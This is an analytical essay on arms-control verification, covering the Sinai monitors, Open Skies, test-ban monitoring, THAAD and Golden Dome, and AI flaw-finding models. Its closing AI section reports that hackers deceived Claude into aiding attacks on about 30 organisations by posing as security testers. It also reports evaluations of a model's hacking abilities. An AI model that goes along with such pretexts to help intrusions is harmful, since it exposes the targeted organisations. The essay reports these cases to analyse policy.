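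By January 1980 the mission had reported 90 violations, all of them minor. All 22 in one six-month period were unauthorised flights, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Fifth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission*. The mission attributed 67 of the 90 to Israel and two to Egypt, and the rest involved unidentified aircraft or people. The monitored area began at the edge of the Israeli zone, but Egyptian troops who crossed their own line were still about five miles away from it, so these figures do not show that Egypt was much more careful.

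The mission may have been more useful for explaining things that were not violations. Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, until the Americans explained what was happening. Both armies later used the mission to warn each other about exercises near the buffer zone.

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979. The Americans stopped watching the passes on 25 January 1980, when the last Israeli forces left the area. The UN force had already left because the Soviet Union opposed renewing its mandate, so the Field Mission took over checking how many troops and weapons each side kept in the Sinai. *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981), a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, says that the mission's area grew from 240 square miles to more than 15,600, which it covered with helicopters and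 a staff of 137. The mission closed when Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982, and a new Multinational Force and Observers replaced it. The auditors expected the whole operation to have cost about $103 million by then.

### What kept the peace in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel did not go to war while the mission was there, but the mission was only one of several changes that made war less likely. The most obvious was the distance between the armies. A first agreement had separated them in January 1974, and they did not return to war in the two years before the American sensors were working. The 1975 agreement widened the buffer zone to about 35 miles near the passes and limited the forces on either side. An attacker would have had to cross this ground with or without sensors in it. *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, credits the demilitarised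 zone under the later peace treaty with creating depth and time for warning.

Both governments had another reason to keep the agreement, because an attack would have put American aid and other gains at risk. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel-United States Memorandum of Understanding* (1975), Washington's promises to Israel on the day of the agreement included long-term military and economic help, advanced equipment such as the F-16 fighter, and oil for at least five years if Israel could not buy enough elsewhere. Egypt recovered its oil fields at Abu Rudays, and Washington promised to consult it if Israel broke the agreement. According to GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), the United States also gave Egypt $13 million worth of help to begin building its listening station.

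The monitoring in the Sinai may have worked mostly because it put Americans between the two sides. The Pentagon had advised that far fewer people could run the sensors remotely, but everyone wanted a visible American presence. Auditors concluded in 1977 that this presence mattered more than the surveillance and reporting. General Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish officer who coordinated the UN missions in the region, wrote that the Americans' equipment was old-fashioned and added very little security, but he agreed that having them in the middle of the Sinai restrained both sides.

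Siilasvuo was proud of his UN troops, who covered a much larger area, so he had some reason to play down the American part. Vannoni worked at an American laboratory's centre for cooperative monitoring and had an interest in emphasising it. He replies that the Egyptian and Israeli stations had no view of the Mitla Pass and only a limited view of the Giddi, so the Americans filled a gap in coverage.

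The monitoring probably did most for peace before it began, because the promise of it persuaded Israel to leave the passes. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, said that there would have been no agreement without it and that he had not been eager to take on the job. He was then trying to get Congress to approve the mission, but Israel's refusal to give up the passes earlier that year supports his account. Once running, the mission helped stop small incidents from growing. It is much harder to credit the mission with the peace treaty, which returned the whole Sinai to Egypt and gave Israel normal relations with its strongest neighbour. Nobody knows how well the system would have coped with a planned attack, because neither side tried one.

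### Open Skies

Unlike the Sinai arrangement, which depended on a third country that both rivals were willing to trust, Open Skies let rivals collect the evidence themselves. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union considered such flights spying. President George H.W. Bush revived it in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The treaty that followed in 1992 took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Members agreed to let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph any part of their territory, including military bases.

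Under the Treaty on Open Skies, each country had to accept as many flights as it was entitled to make. According to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the United States could make 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus could make 42 between them, and each of the other countries could make 12 or fewer. Visitors gave 72 hours' notice before they arrived, which was long enough for the host to suspend a sensitive exercise. The flights were therefore better at revealing bases and large deployments than things a government could hide quickly.

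The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellites can now do slightly better. The observing country normally supplied the aircraft and cameras, so the others needed to be sure that its cameras stayed within the limit. Experts from the member countries inspected every new aircraft and set of sensors, and worked out the minimum height at which the sensors could be used.

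The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) describes further checks. Covers over the camera windows prevented filming on the way to the host country. Ground crews could remove the covers only at an airfield, and inspectors examined them before the observation flight. Inspectors also checked the image-processing software, and officials from the observed country flew on board. These rules still left room for obstruction. The ministry complains that American experts refused without explanation to approve a Russian aircraft with digital cameras in 2013, and took another eight months to agree.

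Both the observing and observed countries received the images, and other members could buy them. This arrangement was much more open than the Sinai system, though Russia thought it favoured NATO. NATO countries could share their pictures of Russia, but they did not fly over one another, so Russia could get pictures of them only by making its own flights.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights, despite years of arguments over access. From 2010 Russia banned flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia claimed that these two regions of Georgia were independent, and the treaty forbade flying that close to a country that was not a member. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. In 2018 the members could not agree on flight quotas because of this dispute, so no regular flights took place.

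In 2014 Russia also limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It said aircraft flying back and forth had disrupted the region's only international airport. Other members replied that the limit broke the treaty and reduced what they could see. Russia claimed one flight could still photograph at least 77 per cent of the region. If so, the loss of coverage was modest, but the limit applied to a place that Russia's neighbours particularly wanted to watch. Crimea became another gap after Russia annexed it because, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, no other member would fly there and so treat it as Russian territory.

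The United States responded with its own restrictions in 2017, limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stops at two air bases. Russia then closed some of its airfields to American observation aircraft. The State Department had expressed serious concerns for years but did not declare Russia in violation until 2018. Davis finds that no other member thought the violations were serious enough to endanger the treaty.

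The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin, and by early June the Air Force had retired both of its Open Skies aircraft. Russia completed its withdrawal that December. Staying in would have let American allies keep photographing Russia, and perhaps pass the pictures to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. The treaty has 32 remaining members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

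The United States lost relatively little information by leaving the Open Skies Treaty because it had excellent satellites. Smaller European countries without their own satellites lost much more when Russia left, since Russia was the country they mostly wanted to see. They also had the least power to keep the treaty's observation flights going.

There is little evidence that Open Skies made war less likely. Images can correct a mistaken fear of attack, but they do little to dissuade a government that intends one. In 2014 Russia accepted 19 flights near its border with Ukraine, and its foreign ministry says they proved there was no military build-up. The photographs could support that claim only for where and when the aircraft flew, and Russia had already seized Crimea. In the winter of 2021 to 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine even though commercial satellites had shown the world its forces gathering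 around the country.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, and about nine-tenths of these are already working.

| Type of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
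| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive gases |

Most stations belong to the countries that host them, but all must meet the same technical standards. The stations send their data to an international centre in Vienna. An explosion's vibrations reach different stations at different times, and analysts use these differences to work out where and when it happened. Every country that has signed the treaty can obtain both the raw data and the centre's analysis, whereas the launch-warning centre planned for Moscow would have shared only processed reports. The Vienna centre leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

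Each station attaches a digital signature to its data so recipients can check that nobody has altered it. Other devices show whether someone has opened the equipment. These measures make it hard for a host country to falsify data, but the host can still withhold it. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for days. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. In a network this large, other countries' stations can often make up for the missing ones, and the interruption itself attracted attention.

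North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no stations, yet the network detected all six of its declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Twenty-two seismic stations recorded the first test, which was small, and about two weeks later a station in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon gas. The gas matters because seismic readings can show that an explosion occurred but not that it was nuclear. After the second test, in 2009, the stations found no traces of the gas. In 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded the third test, and a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days later.

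The monitoring network did not stop North Korea from testing, and North Korea announced the tests itself. But the network gave China, Russia and the United States the same measurements, so they did not have to start by arguing over whose data to believe. It may do more to restrain a government that wants to test in secret, though there would be little evidence that such a government had changed its mind.

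The network operates even though the treaty has never come into force, which would require ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China and the United States signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission to build the stations, and it has run them provisionally since, with money from its members. Russia remained a signatory after 2023 and said that it would keep its stations working. A country that left altogether would lose access to the shared data, although the United States also has a powerful detection network of its own.

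The commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force. This became important in February 2026, when American officials accused China of having secretly carried out a nuclear test explosion in June 2020. China denied it. Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation in Vienna, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with such an explosion. The network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It had recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart, but they were far smaller than that and too weak for analysts to determine the cause. Any signatory could examine the same recordings, but finding better evidence would have required an inspection soon after the event, and neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty that would allow one.

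## Missile defence shared with allies but not with rivals

Since leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, the United States has shared its missile defences mainly with allies. It sells systems, develops them with partners, or operates its own on an ally's territory. It usually offers Russia and China only an assurance that a system is not aimed at them. China punished South Korea for hosting a single battery. Both Russia and China now have to plan for a missile defence system that may cover the whole United States.

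### The THAAD battery in South Korea

In July 2016 the United States and South Korea agreed to place a Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) battery in South Korea, and American troops installed it at Seongju, in the south-east, the next year. The battery's interceptors have a range of about 200 kilometres and hit missiles near the end of their flight. They can defend the south of the country against North Korean missiles, but Seoul is too far away to get much protection. A Chinese missile bound for the United States would fly north towards the Arctic, well out of their reach.

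China complained mostly about the radar at Seongju. CSIS's *Five Types of International Cooperation for Missile Defense*, a brief from a Washington think tank, says the radar can track missiles at least 1,000 kilometres away, which is most of the distance to Beijing. At that range, the curve of the Earth hides anything below an altitude of about 60 kilometres, so the radar could not see a missile on its launch pad but might detect it once it climbed higher.

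Li Bin, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that the radar could watch Chinese missile tests from behind and record how the warheads and decoys looked. If 20 Chinese missiles survived an American first strike, each with one warhead and four convincing decoys, the 44 American interceptors in Alaska and California would face 100 objects. Even if the interceptors never missed, they would stop about nine warheads on average, and about 11 would land. If those recordings helped American radars pick out the warheads, the United States could aim two interceptors at each one and might stop them all.

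The radar in South Korea probably added little to this danger, because Japan already hosted two radars of the same type, which the United States had delivered in 2006 and 2014. Chinese analysts replied that a radar in South Korea would be closer and have a better angle. According to CSIS, China and Russia also worried that the United States could turn the radar towards them and perhaps use it to support offensive weapons.

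American and South Korean officials said the radar would run in its terminal mode, which searches a shorter distance for missiles coming down on South Korea. The radar also has a longer-range mode for watching launches, and crews can reportedly switch between the two within hours. The United States offered to brief Chinese experts on the technology, but China did not take up the offer. A briefing could have explained how the Americans intended to use the radar, but not how they would use it in a war over Taiwan. Observers at the site could have checked the mode in peacetime, much as the United States had offered Russia at the planned Czech radar, but the crew could have sent them home in a crisis.

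China put obvious economic pressure on South Korea without ever formally announcing sanctions. After the South Korean company Lotte gave up a golf course for the battery, Chinese inspectors closed most of its supermarkets in China, citing fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea in March 2017, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to about 4 million in 2017. The United States owned the radar, but South Korea was easier to punish, and other possible host countries could see the economic harm it suffered.

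China and South Korea agreed to repair relations on 31 October 2017. The day before, Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha had told South Korea's parliament that her government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join the American missile defence network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a three-way military alliance. In 2022 a new South Korean government said these "three noes", as they became known, had never been a binding promise, while Beijing claimed that Seoul had also agreed to restrict the existing battery.

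China settled for statements about what South Korea would do next, and the battery stayed where it was. China may simply have wanted a way out of a dispute it was losing. But the terms also fit what Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert, says about Beijing's concerns in *Missile Defense and the Strategic Relationship* (Zhao and Stefanovich, 2023). Chinese experts worry more about what American defences may become than about what they can do now. They also object to missile defence cooperation because it strengthens American alliances in Asia. No technical explanation of a radar could address that objection, and Zhao thinks practical measures to address it are unlikely in the foreseeable future.

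### A shield against every rival

The United States had long told Russia and China that its homeland defences were meant to stop attacks from other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Pentagon's missile defence reviews of 2019 and 2022 called for defences against attacks by rogue states and accidental or unauthorised launches. The United States would rely on nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China.

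On 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. He first called it Iron Dome for America, after an Israeli system, and later Golden Dome. Senator Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, called the order a fundamental shift because it explicitly aimed to counter Russian and Chinese nuclear forces.

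The order gave Russian and Chinese sceptics a good argument. In 2019 Trump had said that the United States wanted to destroy any missile launched at it "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". This contradicted his government's written policy, but Zhao says many Chinese experts took Trump's statement as the real policy. The 2025 order made it the written policy as well. Russia had asked for limits on interceptors during the NATO talks because it thought a later president might drop Obama's assurances, as Trump did in the order.

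The Pentagon plans to connect its existing defences, such as THAAD, Patriot, and the interceptors in Alaska and California, and add new ones. The most ambitious addition is a fleet of interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles in their boost phase, while their engines are still burning, as Spring proposed in 2000.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, had no detailed plans from the Pentagon, so it drew up a design that would broadly meet Trump's order. The design has four layers of interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. One layer has three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, and another has 7,800 satellites.

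All those satellites could engage only ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning. A boost phase lasts only three to five minutes, so an interceptor must already be close, at a height of 300 to 500 kilometres. A satellite that low cannot stay over a launch site, so the United States would need thousands to keep 20 interceptors always in reach, enough for two shots at each missile. Atmospheric drag would also bring each one down in about five years, so it would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year.

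Nitze's cost test can be applied to CBO's space layer, which costs $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles it can engage at once. If the cost rose in proportion, a rival could force the United States to spend another $74 billion by adding one missile to the salvo, which would cost the rival far less. This is only a rough guide, because the satellites could engage more missiles if the rival launched them from widely separated places or at different times. Even so, better engineering would have to cut the cost many times over to match the cost of the rival's extra missile. The satellites would also have to survive an attack, and CBO's figure does not cover protecting them.

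### Costs and progress by late 2026

The official estimates are much lower than CBO's:

| Source | Date | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | May 2025 | $175 billion | A system finished in about three years |
| General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme | March 2026 | $185 billion | Ten years |
| CBO | May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Development, purchase and 20 years of operation |

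According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), CBO thought the Pentagon was either planning a much smaller system than Trump's order described or expecting other budgets to pay for part of it. Guetlein has said outside estimates misunderstand his design, but the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings on it.

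In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public details of a more modest plan. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to defend against a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack meant to kill or cut off the country's leaders. Directed-energy weapons and other new technology would follow by 2035. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that he had told senators in April that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats could not work in the long run.

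Golden Dome was still mostly planning and component tests in late 2026. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that the Army had earmarked an air defence unit for it and that a task force of about 100 people was planning how the system would work. The Pentagon hoped to field an early version by the end of 2027.

In August Guetlein said 12 companies had passed the first round of tests for the space interceptors, all of it on the ground. At the end of the year the Pentagon dropped several companies from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from the work on software to control the interceptors. Flight tests were to begin in 2027. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, adds that Guetlein was prepared to abandon the interceptors if they proved too expensive.

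Funding was also uncertain. Congress had provided about $24 billion for related work in 2025, and the Pentagon asked for another $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027. It put only about $400 million of that request in its regular budget and the rest in a separate bill that might never pass. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said work was continuing on money from the year before (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). Democrats, many of whom doubted the need for the shield, were due to take control of Congress in January.

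Russia and China therefore have little new American hardware to worry about so far. But missiles and silos take years to build, so their planners have to guess what the United States will have in 2035. The official plan and the executive order imply very different answers.

### Terms for Canada and other allies

Trump announced in May 2025 that Canada wanted to join the Golden Dome. He set the price at US$61 billion, or nothing if Canada became the 51st American state (CTV News, *Golden Dome would cost Canada US$61 billion, Trump says*). The prime minister's office replied that Canada would remain independent. In June, Trump raised the price to $71 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump raises the price for Canada's inclusion in the Golden Dome*, 2025).

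Prime Minister Mark Carney still said in early 2026 that Canada would take part if the project served its interests. Canada had declined to join American missile defence in 2005. The defence scholar James Fergusson told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the government had since lifted its restrictions, which he took as a sign that it was now interested.

Canada can offer territory as well as money. The shortest routes for missiles from Russia, China and North Korea cross the Arctic, so radars and interceptors there could engage them earlier. Canada already plans to spend $28.3 billion over two decades on modernising NORAD, the command it has run with the United States since 1958.

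The United States also limits joint control within NORAD, even with Canada, its closest neighbour. An American general commands NORAD and a Canadian is his deputy. Glen VanHerck, who held the top post until 2024, describes the procedure in Breaking Defense's *Canada is still interested in Golden Dome* (2026). If North Korea launches a ballistic missile, NORAD tracks it and decides whether it threatens the continent. To shoot it down, the commander must act in his other job, as head of a purely American command, so Canada has no part in the decision to fire. According to Washington Examiner's *Carney weighs paying for Trump's Golden Dome amid US-Canada trade talks*, one analyst thought Canada would have to work out how to get a say in the new Golden Dome system and what it would cost.

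Other allies have bought, helped to develop or hosted American missile defences. Saudi Arabia agreed in 2018 to pay $15 billion for 44 THAAD launchers and 360 interceptors, which its own forces would operate. Japan helped to develop the SM-3 IIA interceptor and was responsible for its upper rocket stages and nose cone, so it has shared in the technology itself. Americans usually run the systems that other countries host. None of these arrangements gives an ally control over the defence of the United States. If Washington will not share that control with Canada, it is very unlikely to share it with Russia.

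### New START expires

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing the limits if the United States did the same. On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending it. Six days later, Russian officials said they would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, though neither side had to prove it was complying.

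Trump wanted China in the next arms control agreement. *Golden Dome and a New Kind of Nuclear Arms Race*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, reports that Beijing would not discuss limits until the United States and Russia had reduced their own arsenals. Missile defence makes such talks harder. New START's preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, but the Senate declared that the treaty did not restrict American defences. Russia could accept a limit of 1,550 warheads fairly easily when the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, but it would have more reason to hesitate if that number might rise into the thousands.

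Zhao and Stefanovich raise the possibility of a trade in which China would limit its nuclear stockpile and the United States would limit its deployed strategic forces, including missile defences. The two countries could also discuss American defences together with Chinese anti-satellite weapons, since each worries about the other's systems. A Chinese promise not to attack satellites would matter more to the United States if it relied on interceptors in orbit, but China would then be giving up one of its cheapest ways to defeat them.

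China and Russia have both condemned Golden Dome. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) reports that, in a joint statement in May 2025, they accused the United States of trying to undermine their ability to retaliate. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* quotes Beijing as warning that the system would turn "space into a war zone" and Moscow as calling it "very destabilizing". They criticised it together again in May 2026.

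### Whether missile defence drives the build-ups

Russian and Chinese leaders have warned for years that American defences would cause an arms race. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, cites President Dmitry Medvedev's warning in 2011, a detailed complaint by Putin in 2016, and joint Russian and Chinese statements in 2019 and 2022. These statements are consistent, but they may be partly an excuse, like Russia's complaints about the end of the ABM Treaty.

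The design of some Russian and Chinese weapons is evidence that both countries take American missile defences seriously. In 2018 Putin announced several weapons that he said could get past those defences. They included Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could fly low and take an indirect route, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences by staying under water. Both are expensive and difficult ways to deliver a warhead, and Russia would have much less reason to want them if it were sure its ordinary missiles would get through. In 2021 China tested a similar idea by sending a glider partly around the world. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars face north.

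Even in this case the causes are mixed. Avangard, a Russian glider carried by a long-range missile, grew out of a Soviet project of the 1980s, so the work began in response to Reagan's missile defence programme rather than to anything the United States deployed after 2002. Weapons that evade American defences can also be useful in regional wars. Russia has used Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Putin presented in the same speech, with conventional warheads against Ukraine.

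The number of Russian warheads fell after 2002, whereas it should have risen if missile defence drove the size of the arsenal. Russia and the United States agreed to further cuts that year, the same year the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia's last published count under New START, in September 2022, was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Russia responded to American defences by building different kinds of weapons, and the treaty limits probably helped to prevent a larger response.

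China's arsenal did grow, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024 according to Pentagon estimates, and China was building hundreds of new missile silos. Missile defence does not explain the timing well, because the United States had kept the same 44 long-range interceptors since 2017. It also does not fully explain the scale. If only a fifth of Chinese warheads could survive a first strike, as in the worked example, China would need about 220 extra warheads to offset 44 perfect interceptors, but it added around 400.

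But Chinese planners may count more than 44 interceptors. In November 2020 an SM-3 IIA hit a target representing an intercontinental missile, after American officials had insisted for years that the SM-3 was no threat to such weapons. Sankaran notes that the United States could soon have as many as 50 ships able to carry missile defence interceptors. He argues that American technology has moved steadily towards a defence that the United States could quickly turn against Russia or China, whatever its official policy. China had probably begun building its silos before the test, so the test probably did not cause them, but it could well have confirmed what Chinese planners already feared.

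China may also be preparing for threats other than missile defence. American conventional weapons are now accurate enough to destroy some missiles on the ground, and Russian officials have named them alongside missile defence as a danger to strategic stability. Many of the new Chinese silos might be decoys to absorb an attacker's warheads, which would make sense even if the United States had no interceptors. China might also want a larger arsenal to deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan.

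Some American experts suspect that Beijing simply wants the status of a great nuclear power or a wider role for its weapons. Zhao accepts that China has not shown how the sudden appearance of hundreds of silos was a proportionate response to gradual improvements in American defences. But he writes that Chinese technical experts sincerely believe those defences are a danger, though they may be wrong. Beijing has said so little about the silos that nobody outside its government can tell how much each motive mattered.

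The United States is the clearest example, because its officials explained their decisions. In the 1960s the Pentagon planned against a Soviet missile defence "greater than expected", meaning better than the highest intelligence estimates. In 1968 John Foster, its director of research, told senators that the United States had acquired missiles with several warheads to stay ahead of anything the Soviets might do. By the end of the decade the American arsenal could kill half the Soviet population, although the Pentagon had decided that being able to kill a fifth was enough for deterrence. Russian and Chinese planners are unlikely to worry less about an American system that is much more capable than the Soviet one was.

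### The case for building the shield anyway

Supporters of Golden Dome argue that American restraint has not worked. Russia and China have missile defences, and they were expanding their missile forces while the United States limited itself to a small defence. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, says that the government has a duty to protect its citizens from these weapons. He also claimed in 2026 that rivals had already put interceptors in space, though the Space Force later explained that he meant anti-satellite weapons and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm.

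A limited shield might also prevent some kinds of blackmail. Suppose a rival considers firing two or three missiles at American command centres in the hope that the shock will make the United States back down. If the shield could stop a handful, the rival would have to launch many more, and an attack that large would make retaliation much more likely. Protecting leaders and command posts, the safer kind of defence in the worked example, would also help the United States to retaliate. The plan for 2028 is much easier to justify on these grounds than the original order to stop every attack.

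Critics can reply that the rival cannot tell where the first stage will end, because the sensors and communications that protect Washington from a few missiles would also support a much larger system. CBO thought that Russia and China could each overwhelm even its $1.2 trillion design in a full attack with the forces they already had, but might still build more missiles to be sure. If they did, the United States would have paid for the system and would face more missiles. Sankaran therefore wants firm limits on American defences, which could leave room for the narrower mission that Guetlein described.

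### Whether sharing calms competition between allies

CSIS suggests that hosting American defences may discourage allies from deploying offensive weapons that could start regional arms races. An ally with some protection has less need to threaten its neighbours, and American officers who run the system can reassure both sides about its use.

The evidence from East Asia is mixed. Japan and South Korea, which still quarrel over Japan's colonial rule, have shared data on North Korean missiles through an agreement with the United States since 2014 and a direct one since 2016. South Korea announced in 2019 that it would leave the direct agreement, but reversed the decision under American pressure. The arrangement gave the two countries a practical reason to keep talking, but it did not stop either from acquiring offensive weapons. South Korea has built heavier ballistic missiles since it began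 hosting THAAD, and Japan decided in 2022 to buy long-range cruise missiles. Both justified these weapons mainly by pointing to North Korea and China, though, and neither has armed itself primarily against the other.

American protection probably helps to explain why neither South Korea nor Japan has built nuclear weapons, which would be the most dangerous form of competition between them. But most of that protection comes from the American promise to defend them, including with nuclear weapons. Both countries relied on that promise for decades before they had any missile defences, so it is hard to tell how much the interceptors and radars contribute. The promise has become less clear. Chomsky reports in *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions* that the 2026 American defence strategy did not explicitly mention extending nuclear deterrence to allies.

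Sharing has achieved less among more distrustful allies. The Gulf states have wanted to link their missile defence sensors for years, and several own the same American equipment, but regional disputes have hindered them. Bargaining over a shared missile defence system can also damage an alliance. Eric Sauve, a consultant to Canada's defence department, told Breaking Defense that talk of making Canada the 51st state had left Canadians asking whether they could trust the United States again. He still expected NORAD to survive, because he thought the two countries were fully integrated in it and treated Golden Dome as a separate matter.

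## AI cyber defence and the US-China incident channel

AI models that find security flaws are dual-use tools, meaning they serve attack as well as defence. They search software for mistakes that would let an intruder in, and the results are as useful to a hacker who wants to exploit a mistake as to an engineer who wants to repair it. By contrast, if the United States gave China a missile interceptor, Chinese engineers could study it and Chinese troops could defend a city with it, but they could not use it to destroy an American city.

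Even the company that runs such a model may struggle to tell defensive use from offensive use. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. The attribution to China is Anthropic's own, but other attackers could try the same deception, whoever they work for.

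### Repairs, flaws and models

A state with a flaw-finding model could share its repairs, its knowledge of particular flaws, or the model itself.

A software patch fixes a flaw on every machine that installs it. China and the United States both depend on Windows, Android and Linux, so a patch released in one country often reaches the other whether or not anyone decides to share it. But hackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated.

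Slow updating can cause serious damage. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had been using for spying. Hackers published the agency's attack tool in April, and in May, two months after the fix came out, the WannaCry worm used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

Telling a rival about an unrepaired software flaw lets it protect its own systems, for example by switching off the faulty feature, but also gives it a way into the machines of anyone still without a repair. Governments understand this well because they collect flaws themselves. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. Since 2021 China has required software makers to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and some American analysts suspect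 that Chinese intelligence services use the reports.

Sharing the model gives the rival much more. The rival could search its own software for flaws, including secret military programs it would never show to foreigners, but it could also search American software. If the rival had a copy on its own computers, the United States could not take the model back or see what the rival was looking for. If the rival used the model over the internet, an American company could monitor its use and cut off access, but few governments would send secret code to a rival's servers.

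### What a head start is worth

Suppose an American model finds 1,000 flaws in software that both countries use, and developers repair 600 of them within a month (these figures are invented). Anyone with an equally good model can find and exploit the other 400. The table shows how many flaws are left for a rival that gets an equal model later, if developers keep repairing 60% of the remaining flaws each month.

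| Months until the rival has an equal model | Flaws left at 60% repaired a month | Flaws left at 20% repaired a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 800 |
| 2 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 64 | 512 |

Keeping the model from rivals for a few months is therefore very useful if developers fix flaws quickly, but much less so if they don't. Even the slower rate may be optimistic, because developers tend to fix the easy flaws first, and some machines, such as old hospital scanners and factory controllers, may never get an update.

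The same head start looks worse to China. Suppose the model could also find 300 flaws in software that only Chinese organisations use. American companies have little reason to look for these flaws, and China lacks the tool to find them. An American intelligence agency might find them and keep them for use against China, and China could not tell whether it had. The model would create the same security dilemma as a missile shield, and China would have good reason to build an equal model quickly.

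If the United States gave China the model, China could repair the 300 flaws, but it could also exploit the 400 that remained in American systems. Sharing only a list of the 300 flaws would be much safer, because no American organisation uses the affected software. This would be somewhat like telling Moscow about coded locks in 1962, because it would make a rival safer without giving it a weapon. But American intelligence agencies would lose a way of spying on China, and China might suspect that the list left out the most useful flaws.

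### Restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their products before other AI developers had equally capable models. According to Anthropic, software makers had so far repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found.

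The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking challenges. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, the simulated network had no active defenders.

Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview at all, whereas OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Restricting functions lets many more people use a model for ordinary work, but the company has to recognise dangerous requests, including those from hackers who claim to be testing defences.

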